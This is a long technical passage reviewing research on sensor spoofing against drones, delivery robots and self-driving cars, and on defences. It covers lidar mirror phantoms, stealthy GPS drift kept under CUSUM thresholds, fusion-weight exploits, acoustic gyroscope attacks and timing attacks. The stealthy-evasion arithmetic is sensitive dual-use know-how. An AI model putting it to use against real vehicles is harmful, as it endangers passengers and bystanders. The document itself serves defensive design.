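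A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second (5.4 kilometres per hour) is about as fast as the fastest targets in the older experiments, so its low speed offers little reassurance. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on how a lidar-equipped robot works out its position during a long drive, so an attacker may be able to mislead such a robot about where it is as well as what is in front of it.

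Mirrors avoid most of the technical difficulties. When a lidar pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and comes back the same way, the lidar assumes that it travelled in a straight line. It therefore reports an object at this distance:

apparent distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to wall

If a mirror is 6 metres from the lidar and a wall is 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports an obstacle 11 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The attacker doesn't need a laser or any knowledge of the car's software. Random timing and pulse signatures probably don't prevent this attack, because the reflected light came from the lidar itself.

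Yahia and colleagues used about $60 worth of mirrors to spoof a car's lidar. In one experiment, a cone 50 centimetres tall and 4 metres in front of the car disappeared from the lidar data at every mirror angle they tried. In another, their largest set of mirrors produced a phantom roughly the size and shape of a vehicle. A phantom of this kind triggered emergency braking in a test vehicle running Autoware.

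These experiments took place in a closed car park and on the road beside it. The car stood still for the cone test and approached the phantom at no more than 8 kilometres per hour. The mirror that hid the cone stood between the cone and the car, so a car that drove on would have hit the mirror first. The phantom seems the more practical attack, since its mirrors can stand beside the road.

An unreliable attack can still be worthwhile if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose a roadside attack works on only 5% of the vehicles that pass, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

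1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This helps an attacker who wants to cause an accident and doesn't care which vehicle has it. An attacker who wants to harm a particular passenger may get only one attempt, and would need a far more reliable method. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of failed attempts. A company that notices several of its cars braking at the same corner will probably send someone to look.

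### Spoofing outside the laboratory

Almost all the evidence for attacks on lidars and motion sensors comes from experiments. Satellite navigation is the main exception, with extensive records of interference affecting aircraft and ships.

EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 aviation interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also cites a separate working group's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures are compatible because the first counts interference events, including jamming, while the second counts flights, and one transmitter can affect many flights. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) reports that spoofing and jamming attacks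 on aviation systems have delayed flights and put safety at risk, and that the Federal Aviation Administration needs to do more to prevent them.

Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 ships and identified 22 hot spots for GPS spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), an article from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. The article also mentions the MSC Antonia, which ran aground off the Saudi port of Jeddah in May 2025.

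The most famous drone case, Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, remains disputed. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had spoofed the drone's GPS to make it land, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

Some recent incidents that people loosely call spoofing were probably jamming. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) describes interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that a Finnair flight to Kuopio, Finland, had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach. The crew switched to a different runway direction and landed on time. A drone that depends on GPS to land may have no such alternative.

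The people behind this interference often aren't targeting the vehicles they affect. EconoTimes attributes the growing exposure of civilian aircraft and ships to military competition over radio signals. A delivery drone near a conflict could therefore receive a false position even if nobody had studied its software or targeted it. The spoofing might continue for hours, far longer than the attacks in the recovery trials.

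Vehicle security standards include formal ratings of attack feasibility, but a designer can already use this evidence to draw a rough distinction between satellite spoofing and lidar attacks. Anyone who operates drones near a known hot spot should expect satellite spoofing as they expect bad weather, and plan routes and landing places accordingly. An attack on a robot's lidar is less likely on any given day, because someone has to choose that robot or that street and bring the right equipment.

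## Whether a robot can tell in time that it is being deceived

A robot's stopping and recovery responses both start only after the spoofing is detected. The recovery method DeLorean, for example, does nothing until a separate detector triggers it, and a failsafe that lands a drone cannot prevent a crash if detection comes too late.

How soon a robot must detect the deception depends on which sensor is spoofed. A quadcopter that corrects for a false roll of 46 degrees per second, as the 3DR Solo did before it crashed, tilts about 9 degrees in 0.2 seconds and 46 degrees in one second. A false satellite position that moves 0.4 metres per second can be much harder to detect, but the robot has more time, since the attack takes 5 seconds to push a delivery robot 2 metres sideways to the kerb.

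### From a residual to an alarm

The software sensors used for recovery detect an attack by adding up residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual readings, over a fixed window of time. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, instead keep a running total called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each check, their software adds the size of the residual and subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise:

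new total = max(0, old total + |residual| − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot checks its satellite position once a second, with an allowance of 0.5 metres and a threshold of 2 metres. A signal that bounces off a building makes one reading wrong by 1.7 metres, which is 1.2 metres more than the allowance, so the total rises from zero to 1.2 metres. If the next residuals are only 0.2 metres, the total falls by 0.3 metres each second and returns to zero without an alarm. If the residual stays at 1.7 metres, the total reaches 2.4 metres at the second check and the alarm sounds.

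Quinonez and colleagues point out that with a fixed window, a weak attack may not build up a large enough total before the window ends and the count restarts from zero. The cumulative sum does not restart at the end of a fixed window.

### Drifting too slowly to notice

Each prediction starts from the robot's estimate of its position. If the filter accepts a slightly false reading, the next prediction starts from a slightly false position, and the attacker can add another small error without increasing the residual.

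Suppose the attacker moves the false position 0.4 metres to the left every second. If the filter accepts each step in full, the residual is always 0.4 metres, which is below the allowance of 0.5, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. After a minute the estimate is wrong by 24 metres, and the robot is 24 metres to the right of where it should be because it has been correcting for a movement that wasn't happening. A sudden jump of 24 metres would have triggered the alarm at the first check.

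A filter that accepts only part of each step is harder to spoof. With the weight K at 0.25, the estimate lags behind the false position and the residuals grow. The alarm sounds after 6 seconds, when the estimate is wrong by 1.4 metres. To avoid detection, the attacker has to slow the drift to 0.125 metres per second, which still shifts the estimate by about 7 metres in a minute, enough to put the robot in traffic. A lower K would slow the attack further, but the robot would also take longer to correct genuine errors.

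Quinonez and colleagues worked out that an attacker who knows the model, the allowance and the threshold can use up the threshold at the start, then add an error equal to the allowance at every check. The threshold therefore limits the initial jump, and the allowance limits how fast the attacker can add error after that without being detected.

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) demonstrated stealthy attacks on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover. Detectors based on control models missed the attacks, even though they could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradual errors in satellite positioning also threaten cars that combine several sensors to find their position.

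One remedy is to keep a second estimate of position that ignores the suspect sensor. Suppose a drone makes this estimate from an accelerometer with the same bias as before, 0.05 metres per second squared. A false position drifting at 0.4 metres per second stands out most after 8 seconds, when it has moved 3.2 metres and the accelerometer's error is only 1.6 metres. After 16 seconds the two errors are equal, and the comparison no longer helps. If the drift is 0.1 metres per second, it never exceeds the accelerometer's error by more than 0.1 metres, which is too little to distinguish from noise. A camera or wheel sensor that measures speed directly would keep the comparison useful for longer.

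### The cost of false alarms

A smaller allowance would catch slower drifts but cause more false alarms. At ten checks a second, a robot with one false alarm per 100,000 checks would stop unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. A company with 200 such robots working ten hours a day would have 720 unneeded stops a day. To reduce this to one per robot every 1,000 hours, the detector could give no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks.

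Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. A rate of 2% means a false alarm on one trip in 50 if they counted trips, but one every 5 seconds if they counted checks made ten times a second. Quinonez and colleagues use a more practical measure for undetected attacks, plotting the largest deviation an attacker can cause against the expected time between false alarms. A designer can then see how much more deviation a less sensitive alarm would allow.

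A robot can also learn from experience what is normal. In *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle*, Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues had a wheeled robot learn the normal range of its signals by driving along a 28-metre corridor with an uneven stone floor. A sensitivity setting made the ranges wider or narrower, and the robot gave less weight to signals that often looked abnormal in harmless runs. It also treated an unusually low number of anomalies as suspicious, which is sensible because real sensors on a rough floor always produce some.

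### Better models of the vehicle

A more accurate model of the vehicle makes the residuals smaller in normal operation. Engineers can then slow undetected attacks by reducing the allowance, without causing more false alarms.

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018), Choi, Lee and colleagues fitted linear equations to recorded missions, a method much like the one used for the later software sensors. They used fixed windows so that a gust of wind wouldn't trigger the alarm. Their detector ran on 11 vehicles, gave no false alarms in normal operation and added less than 2.3% to the running time. They assumed that an outside attacker couldn't know the controller's internal state precisely, and that false readings would therefore soon contradict the model.

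Quinonez and colleagues replaced the linear equations with the 12 nonlinear ones that describe a quadcopter's flight. These are more accurate because the motors' effect depends on the drone's tilt. Engineers only have to fit a few numbers for each drone, such as its mass and propeller thrust.

In one test, the new detector raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after a GPS attack on a drone began. In another, false camera images shifted the line that a small car was following by half a metre, and the detector raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. On the drone, it caught nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The researchers' own version of the 2018 method could catch as many only with a false-alarm rate of about 40%. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the researchers used a 3-second window for the 2018 method, whereas Choi and colleagues chose the window to suit each vehicle.

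Their test against an attacker who knows the detector is more informative. They falsified a drone's altitude for 20 seconds while keeping each detector's total below its threshold. With the 2018 method, the drone crashed without an alarm. The new detector also missed the attack, but the drone moved only slightly from its altitude and returned when the attack ended. A detector can protect a robot without detecting every attack, as long as the attacks it misses are too weak to do much harm.

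Wind remains a problem because the drone's model didn't include it. The real drone flew when there was little wind, but in simulation a gust caused false alarms. Adding a wind sensor to the simulated drone helped prevent them. A drone that delivers parcels outdoors would need something similar, and its designers would have to consider how an attacker might spoof the wind sensor.

### Checking position against the view

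A camera can expose false positions that agree with the vehicle's model. If satellite navigation shows that a car has moved 2 metres to the left, the buildings and kerbs in the camera image should have shifted to match. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built on this principle. The detector finds distinctive points in successive images, calculates their three-dimensional positions, and predicts where they should appear in the next image. A large prediction error suggests that the car's estimated movement is false.

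The same points can reveal a hidden object. If a vehicle disappears from the detector's list but its points are still where PhyScout predicted, the vehicle is probably still there. PhyScout also raises an alarm if the label changes from "car" to "bird" while the points stay consistent.

In simulation, PhyScout detected the attacks in 55 to 75 milliseconds. False data took 208 milliseconds to pass through Baidu's Apollo system and reach the controls, so the alarm could arrive before the car acted on that data.

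In one simulated drift, the false position moved by 0.2 metres per frame for ten frames, and PhyScout's error rose to more than three times the alarm threshold. At ten frames a second this would be 2 metres per second, five times as fast as the drift in the delivery robot example. The test doesn't show whether PhyScout would catch the slower drift.

Xu and colleagues also drove a small robot indoors at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs, some of which they had altered so that a detector would miss them. PhyScout detected every altered sign and gave no false alarms. But the trials included at most 60 runs with ordinary signs, and a system with a false-alarm rate of 5% per run would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 60 runs.

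Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout against an attacker who knows the system, but their tests are only partly relevant to spoofing. They tried to increase PhyScout's error by moving points in the image or adding patches. They had to move more than 62% of the points to have an effect, and the patches they tested hardly changed the error. This is good evidence that an attacker can't easily trigger a false alarm about the car's position. But the tests didn't try to keep the error small, which an attacker would have to do to divert the car without an alarm.

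Researchers have tested two related detectors against attackers who adapted to them. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that compares an object's label with its movement and also uses information such as the vehicle's own speed. The paper reports that the detector catches 99% of adaptive attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that also checks for consistency, and reports that it withstands adaptive attacks. The defence was tested in real driving as well as on recorded data.

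### Removing false points from lidar data

Some defences correct the data instead of just raising an alarm. An attacker can hide a parked car from a lidar's object detector by placing other objects around it, such as billboards hanging from drones. The lidar still receives reflections from the car, but the extra points make the detector's neural network miss it. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the car's surface from the whole cluster of points. Their software deletes points too far from that surface and passes the rest to the object detector.

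Without this defence, the object detector found the hidden car in only 11% to 26% of cases, depending on the attack. With it, the detector found the car in 88% to 95% of attacked frames. The defence processed each frame in less than 0.06 seconds, in which a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 1 metre. An earlier method needed 2 to 3 seconds per frame, in which the same car would travel up to 50 metres. The hidden cars in these tests were only 10 to 50 metres away.

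The defence also worked against attacks missing from its training data, with detection rates of 87% to 92%. When trained only on random clusters of points, it still found the car in 72% to 90% of frames.

The four attacks in these tests were all older than the defence, so their inventors could not have designed them to defeat it. *Dynamic Defense for Car-borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) criticises lidar defences in general for taking too little account of attackers who adapt. It proposes generating new detection models while the car is driving and combining their results, so that an attacker can't prepare for one fixed model.

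### Signing satellite signals

A digital signature lets a receiver check where a message came from without predicting what it should contain. Civil GPS signals have no such protection, as Khan (2021) explains in *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*. Galileo, the European satellite system, has a service called OSNMA that authenticates its navigation data, including the satellites' orbits. Existing receivers need new firmware to use it.

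Signatures have an important advantage over residuals because an attacker who knows exactly how signing works still cannot forge a message without the secret key. Introducing the forgery gradually does not help either, because even a small change to the data invalidates the signature.

Khan notes that OSNMA, Galileo's signature scheme, doesn't authenticate the ranging measurements. An attacker can therefore falsify the receiver's position by delaying a genuine signal, which leaves the signature intact. A delay of 100 billionths of a second adds 30 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. OSNMA makes spoofing harder, but a robot still needs to check whether its position is plausible.

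The results for these methods aren't a ranking, because the researchers tested different attacks and counted errors differently.

| Method | Reported result | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear vehicle model (Choi and colleagues) | No false alarms in normal operation on 11 vehicles | Crashed a drone without an alarm in a later test |
| Nonlinear vehicle model (Quinonez and colleagues) | Nearly all attacks caught, under 2% false alarms, alarm within 0.2 seconds in two examples | Avoided the alarm but caused little deviation |
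| Points in camera images (Xu and colleagues) | All altered signs caught in small trials, no false alarms, delay under 0.1 seconds | Could not easily increase the error; no test of a stealthy drift |
| Labels and movement (Man and colleagues) | 99% caught, 5% false alarms | The reported result is for this attacker |
| Cleaned lidar data (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | Hidden car found in 88% to 95% of attacked frames, under 0.06 seconds each | Main tests used older attacks |
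| Signed Galileo data (Khan) | Authenticates navigation data | Cannot forge the data without the key, but can delay the signals |

### Treating an alarm as evidence

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker targets one trip in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary trips. In 10,000 trips it will give about 500 false alarms and one real alarm. Without other evidence, the chance that an alarm is real is therefore about 0.2%.

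Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, propose that a robot should weigh each alarm instead of acting on it immediately. Their method, LASE-AD, keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack. It updates the probability with Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

new odds of an attack = old odds × (chance of an alarm during an attack / chance of an alarm without one)

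In their experiments, the researchers assumed that the detector misses 30% of attacks and has a 5% false alarm rate, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 14 (0.70 / 0.05). If the probability of an attack starts at 1%, one alarm raises it to 12%, a second to 66% and a third to 97%. This calculation treats the alarms as independent, but one false alarm often follows another, which LASE-AD takes into account.

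LASE-AD also uses a map of which sensors contribute to which estimates. Andersson and Dán tested it on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The cart's wheel sensor measures its position and speed, while a camera measures its position and the angle of the pole. If both the position and the speed look wrong, the wheel sensor is more likely to be the spoofed one than the camera. When the probability that a sensor is being spoofed is high enough, the software stops using it and recalculates the recent estimates without it.

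If the probability is in an uncertain middle range, LASE-AD can test the sensor by pushing the cart. It estimates the cart's state with and without the suspect sensor, then chooses a push that is safe under both estimates and should have clearly different effects under each. The next readings show which estimate was better.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of each type of attack and counted a failure whenever the pole fell. During the longer attacks, all five alternatives failed every time. One of them relied on predictions instead of any sensors after an alarm, and it failed even though the researchers told it when the attack had ended. LASE-AD failed much less often, and probing helped most when the attack involved several sensors.

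So far this evidence comes only from a ten-second simulation of a cart and pole, in which the attacks added fixed errors to the sensor readings. Andersson and Dán leave tests on real vehicles to future work. A drone or delivery robot would also need enough space to probe safely.

A slow drift could still defeat the method, because LASE-AD gets its alarms from the cumulative-sum detector in SAVIOR. A drift that stays below the detector's allowance raises no alarms, and each check without an alarm makes an attack seem less likely. With the same error rates, one such check would lower the estimated probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.3%, so the robot would have no reason to probe.

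Probing at regular intervals would solve this only if the robot's response to the probe depends on the quantity in doubt. The same push affects the cart differently depending on the pole's angle, but a delivery robot responds to its steering in the same way whether it is in the middle of the pavement or 2 metres to the left. To detect a false position reading, it needs another sensor that the attacker hasn't spoofed.

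## Whether different sensors stay independent under attack

A second sensor can expose a false reading only if the attack hasn't affected it too. Random faults rarely affect both sensors at once, but a single event can disable several components that were supposed to fail independently. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an attacker can look for a way to cause one.

Sensors can lose their independence if they use the same physical principle, observe the same object, feed the same software, or share a clock, power supply or mounting. The remedy depends on the cause. A second gyroscope of a different model may withstand a sound that disturbs the first, but it won't help if the fusion software relies on the wrong sensor.

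### One sound and several gyroscopes

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models by playing single tones from a small loudspeaker 10 centimetres away. The gyroscopes were stationary, so their readings should have stayed almost constant. Seven models gave strongly disturbed readings at certain frequencies. In the worst case, the standard deviation of the readings grew by a factor of 31.

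All 12 copies of one gyroscope that the researchers tested responded most strongly within the same narrow band of frequencies, 400 hertz wide. A drone that carried two spares of this gyroscope would therefore probably lose all three to one tone, and a majority vote would fail. This is an inference, because the researchers tested the chips separately.

They also flew two drones with different gyroscopes, each carrying a loudspeaker 10 centimetres above the chip. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other flew normally because the sound disturbed only its gyroscope's measurement of rotation about the vertical axis, and the drone could also measure its heading with a magnetometer, an electronic compass. The sound didn't affect the magnetometer, which relies on magnetism. The magnetometer would have helped less if the sound had disturbed the drone's measurements of roll and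 pitch.

An accelerometer may be a less independent check on a gyroscope than a compass is. Manufacturers often put both sensors in the same package, and Son and colleagues found that loud sound at certain frequencies disturbed some accelerometers too.

Later work supports mixing different sensor models, because an attacker would then need several tones at once, and Kim and colleagues found that these interfere with one another. Zhang and colleagues report that Pixhawk flight controllers already combine inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies, and that some researchers add motor-speed sensors. Xiao and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, a single accelerometer with several sensing elements that have different resonant frequencies.

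Shielding also helps, but less. When Son and colleagues put a barrier between the loudspeaker and one gyroscope, the disturbance fell to between 16% and 60% of its original level, depending on the axis. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bed for acoustic attacks and examines how a drone could recover from them.

### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Cameras and lidars work on different principles, so a sticker that changes what a camera records barely affects a lidar, which measures shape. False laser pulses can deceive a lidar, but researchers hadn't yet shown that such pulses could also fool a camera's object detector when Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They looked for a single attack that would work on both sensors.

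Researchers altered an object's shape because shape affects both the points a lidar measures and the image a camera records. Their software started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and made many small changes to its surface. It simulated how each version would appear to both sensors and kept the changes that made the object harder to detect. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

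The researchers tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. The objects avoided detection in more than 91% of cases. In a simulator, a car driven by Baidu's Apollo hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary one.

They also 3D-printed their designs, and a real lidar on a vehicle failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature version of the scene, both the camera and the lidar missed an object at 85% to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. These tests are good evidence that one object can evade detection by two very different sensors, although the collisions happened only in simulation.

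The attack requires a lot of preparation. Cao, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the fusion software and has recorded the target road in advance. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm still worked against others about 75% of the time, so an attacker with less knowledge might succeed too. In a later paper on a laser attack, Cao and another team note that such objects must be made with extreme accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe newer designs that narrow the gap between the points an attacker expects and those a real lidar records.

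A separate emergency brake, based on radar or ultrasound, might still stop the car for the cone. Cao, Wang and colleagues argue that such brakes are unreliable, citing a study in which the brakes in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and that a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. But a brake that works 40% of the time would still prevent some of the crashes in their simulation.

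### Fusion rules that let one sensor decide

An attacker may not need to deceive both sensors. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses a laser to make a lidar discard its measurements of a real object. The attack exploits two sensible design choices. By default, the lidars examined in the paper keep only the strongest reflection from each pulse, and the lidar or the driving software deletes points that are too close, since these often come from rain or the vehicle's own roof. A strong false reflection that seems to come from very near the sensor therefore replaces the real one, and a filter then deletes the false one.

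The team tested this on a car driving at about 5 kilometres per hour towards a real traffic cone, starting 5 metres away. The attack's success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them.

The researchers simulated the attack on recorded data for 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles to find out whether a camera would compensate. They left the camera images unchanged and tested three fusion models. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model detected.

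| Fusion model | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, lidar points removed | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73 | 4 | 72 | 6 |
| AVOD | 80 | 3 | 82 | 8 |
| Autoware | 63 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

Autoware's fusion rule accepts an object only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half. Because there was no lidar detection to match, the software discarded the camera's detection.

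The figures somewhat overstate how much information the attack destroyed, because a detection counted only if the model located the object accurately. A camera may detect a pedestrian without measuring the exact distance. When the researchers averaged over stricter and looser accuracy standards, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29% of the vehicles, down from 78% before the attack. A planner that slowed down for any pedestrian in the camera image, even at an uncertain distance, could use some of the information these models discarded.

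The effect of an attack on one sensor depends heavily on the fusion rule. Suppose a camera and a lidar each independently miss a pedestrian in 5% of frames. A rule that requires both to agree misses the pedestrian in 9.75% of frames, while a rule that accepts a detection from either misses only 0.25%. If an attacker then hides the pedestrian from the lidar, the first rule misses the pedestrian in every frame and the second in 5% of frames. However, the second rule also lets an attacker create a phantom pedestrian by spoofing only one sensor.

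Requiring sensors to agree doesn't fully prevent phantoms either. An ordinary camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance. If there is a real car 40 metres ahead, an attacker can add false lidar points 15 metres ahead in the same direction, and they will seem to match the image. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) used this kind of geometry. Zhang and colleagues explain that this attack targeted only the lidar, but placed the false points where the lidar would dominate the fused result. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack.

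One possible defence is to compare sizes. A car at 15 metres should look about 2.7 times as wide as the same car at 40 metres, so software that estimates distance from apparent size could detect a conflict with the distance another sensor reports. The fusion rule would have to include this check explicitly.

### When satellite positioning takes over

Software that estimates a vehicle's position faces a similar problem. It usually gives more weight to the sensors it considers more precise. With just two position sensors, a satellite receiver and a lidar that matches its surroundings to a map, the receiver's weight is:

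satellite weight = lidar error² / (lidar error² + satellite error²)

Suppose the software expects a typical error of 0.1 metres from the lidar and 0.5 metres from the satellite receiver. The receiver's weight is then about 4%, and a false satellite position 1 metre to the left shifts the estimate by only 4 centimetres. On a featureless stretch of road, the expected lidar error might rise to 1 metre. The receiver's weight would then be 80%, and the same false position would shift the estimate by 80 centimetres.

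Shen and colleagues' *Drift with Devil* exploits this effect in a system that combines GPS, lidar and inertial sensors. According to Xiao and colleagues, GPS dominates when the lidar and inertial measurements are both highly uncertain, and spoofing can then take over the fused position. Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker starts with small errors, waits until GPS dominates, and then increases the errors until the car leaves the road. They consider sustaining the spoofing the main difficulty.

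Once spoofing has shifted the position estimate, the correct lidar position may look wrong. A filter that rejects readings far from its own estimate could then discard the only data that would have corrected it.

The same weakness affects measurements of tilt. Xiao and colleagues describe experiments in which Nashimoto and colleagues attacked systems that combine a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Spoofing one sensor was enough to change the measured tilt if the fusion method relied mainly on that sensor.

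A designer could limit the weight given to any one sensor. With a limit of 20%, the false position above would shift the estimate by 20 centimetres instead of 80 in one update. If the spoofing continues, the limit only delays the error. The robot should also slow down, because its better position sensor has become unreliable.

### Shared clocks, power, mountings and weather

Fusion software has to combine readings taken at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded driving scene and passed the scene to BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar detector. The detector misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. The lidar measurements were accurate but a second old, so a car approaching at 10 metres per second would appear 10 metres farther away in the lidar data than in the camera image.

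The researchers added this delay directly to the data, so their test shows the weakness but doesn't carry out an attack. Other attacks on detection software have caused delays of more than 8 seconds. Software can guard against delays by not combining readings with very different timestamps, provided the timestamps are right. Satellite spoofing can falsify time as well as position, so if a robot sets its sensors' clocks by satellite, an attacker might be able to disturb all of them.

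Sensors may also depend on one another's data. On a car travelling at 15 metres per second, a lidar that takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings moves 1.5 metres during the scan. Software has to correct for this movement, and some systems use satellite positions to do so, which means a spoofed position can distort the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is practical, but a designer who uses lidar to check GPS should still find out whether the lidar data depends on GPS.

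They also tested the effect of an error of less than a metre in a car's estimate of its own position. The error shifted the apparent paths of all the surrounding vehicles. In one case, the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

Electrical interference can travel along a shared power supply. Xiao and colleagues conclude that redundant sensors don't protect against this, because the injected signal can reach all of them. A factory arm connected to the mains is more exposed than a drone in flight, which has no external cable. A delivery robot would be exposed mainly while charging.

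A shared mounting can carry vibration to more than one sensor. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors in certain places on a circuit board give inaccurate readings because the assembled system has its own resonant frequencies. Two gyroscope models that resonate at different frequencies might therefore both respond to a vibration of the board that holds them. Sound can also affect a camera by disturbing the motion sensors that stabilise the image. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that blurred the picture and caused detection to fail.

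Weather is outside the attacker's control, but an attacker can wait for it. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, examine how rain affects both lidar attacks and the defences against them. In their model, the fraction of laser light that gets through the rain is:

surviving fraction = e^(−0.01 × R^0.6 × distance travelled)

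Here R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and the distance is in metres. In heavy rain of 30 millimetres per hour, about 5% of a lidar pulse's light survives the 40-metre round trip to an object 20 metres away. A false pulse from an attacker at the same distance travels only 20 metres, so about 21% of its light survives. Rain also shortens the attacker's range, but it weakens the real reflection more.

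Rain undermines some of the checks on lidar data. One type of defence looks for the "shadow" behind an object, where the lidar should record no points. Wet roads reflect laser light away from the sensor, which leaves gaps that look like shadows. In one comparison, lidar recorded over 90% fewer ground points beyond 12 metres in heavy rain. Capraru and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-placed false points can be enough to create a phantom vehicle in these conditions. If the car's positioning software gives GPS more weight when lidar data is poor, a spoofed satellite signal will also have more effect in the same rain.

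### How much extra sensors still help

Extra sensors can still help under these attacks. Most studies of lidar spoofing used a single lidar, while many self-driving cars carry several with overlapping views. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested whether the other lidars would fill in what an attacker had removed.

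The researchers built a simulated car that used Autoware and placed it in 3,115 scenes. The car had one lidar on its roof, two stacked about 7 centimetres apart, or three in a row, 55 centimetres apart. The researchers attacked only the central lidar. In one attack, they moved up to 400 of an object's points to false positions. In the other, they deleted every point in a sector up to 40 degrees wide, as in the attack by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues.

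Extra lidars made the attacks much less successful when the hidden object was a vehicle. At full strength, the attack that moved points succeeded 75% less often against two lidars than against one, and 83% less often against three. For the attack that deleted points, the reductions were 65% and 83%. If an attack worked 60% of the time against one lidar, an 83% reduction would lower that to about 10%.

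The results for pedestrians are much weaker evidence. With one lidar, the detector found fewer than 5% of them even without an attack, so there was little for the attacker to hide.

The extra lidars worked because Autoware combines the points from all of them before it looks for objects, so one working lidar can restore a car that an attack has hidden from another. Combining the points would also let one spoofed lidar add a phantom object, but Lee and colleagues tested only attacks that hide objects.

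The spacing of the lidars may also matter more on a real road than in the simulation. Capraru and colleagues describe road tests in which attackers widened the laser beam to about 8 centimetres to make aiming easier. A beam that wide could reach both of the stacked lidars, but an attacker would probably need separate beams for lidars 55 centimetres apart. Using one beam against the stacked pair would also require suitable timing for each lidar, although Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues' removal attack didn't have to predict a lidar's timing.

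Attacking several sensors separately is hard. Capraru and colleagues estimate that the equipment for one physical lidar attack weighs at least 20 kilograms, including 3 kilograms on the roof of the attacker's car. An attacker could share the computer and power supply between several lasers, but would have to aim each laser separately. Lee and colleagues knew of no published attack that synchronised several lidar spoofers. If three attacks each worked independently in 70% of frames, all three would work in the same frame only about 34% of the time.

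Cao, Wang and colleagues considered attacking the camera with a sticker and the lidar with a laser, but rejected the idea because it would cost more, be easier to notice and require precise synchronisation. Their altered cone deceived both sensors without these difficulties, so a designer should look first for a single cause that can deceive several sensors.

### Checking each pair of sensors

A designer can test for independence by asking, for each pair of sensors, whether one signal, one object or one piece of code could deceive both. "One signal" should include anything that travels through shared wiring or a shared mounting. The table applies this test to some sensors a delivery robot might carry.

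| Pair | One signal? | One object? | One piece of code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gyroscopes of the same model | Yes, one sound | No | Yes, the filter that combines them |
| Gyroscope and stabilised camera | Possibly, one sound | No | Yes, if one filter uses both |
| Camera and lidar | Unclear, since a laser affects both | Yes, one altered shape | Yes, the fusion rule |
| Two lidars close together | Yes, if one beam reaches both | Yes, one altered shape | Yes, the filter for close points |
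| Satellite receiver and lidar | Only through shared wiring | No | Yes, if satellite positions correct the lidar data |
| Satellite receiver and magnetic wheel sensor | Only through shared wiring | No | Yes, the position filter |

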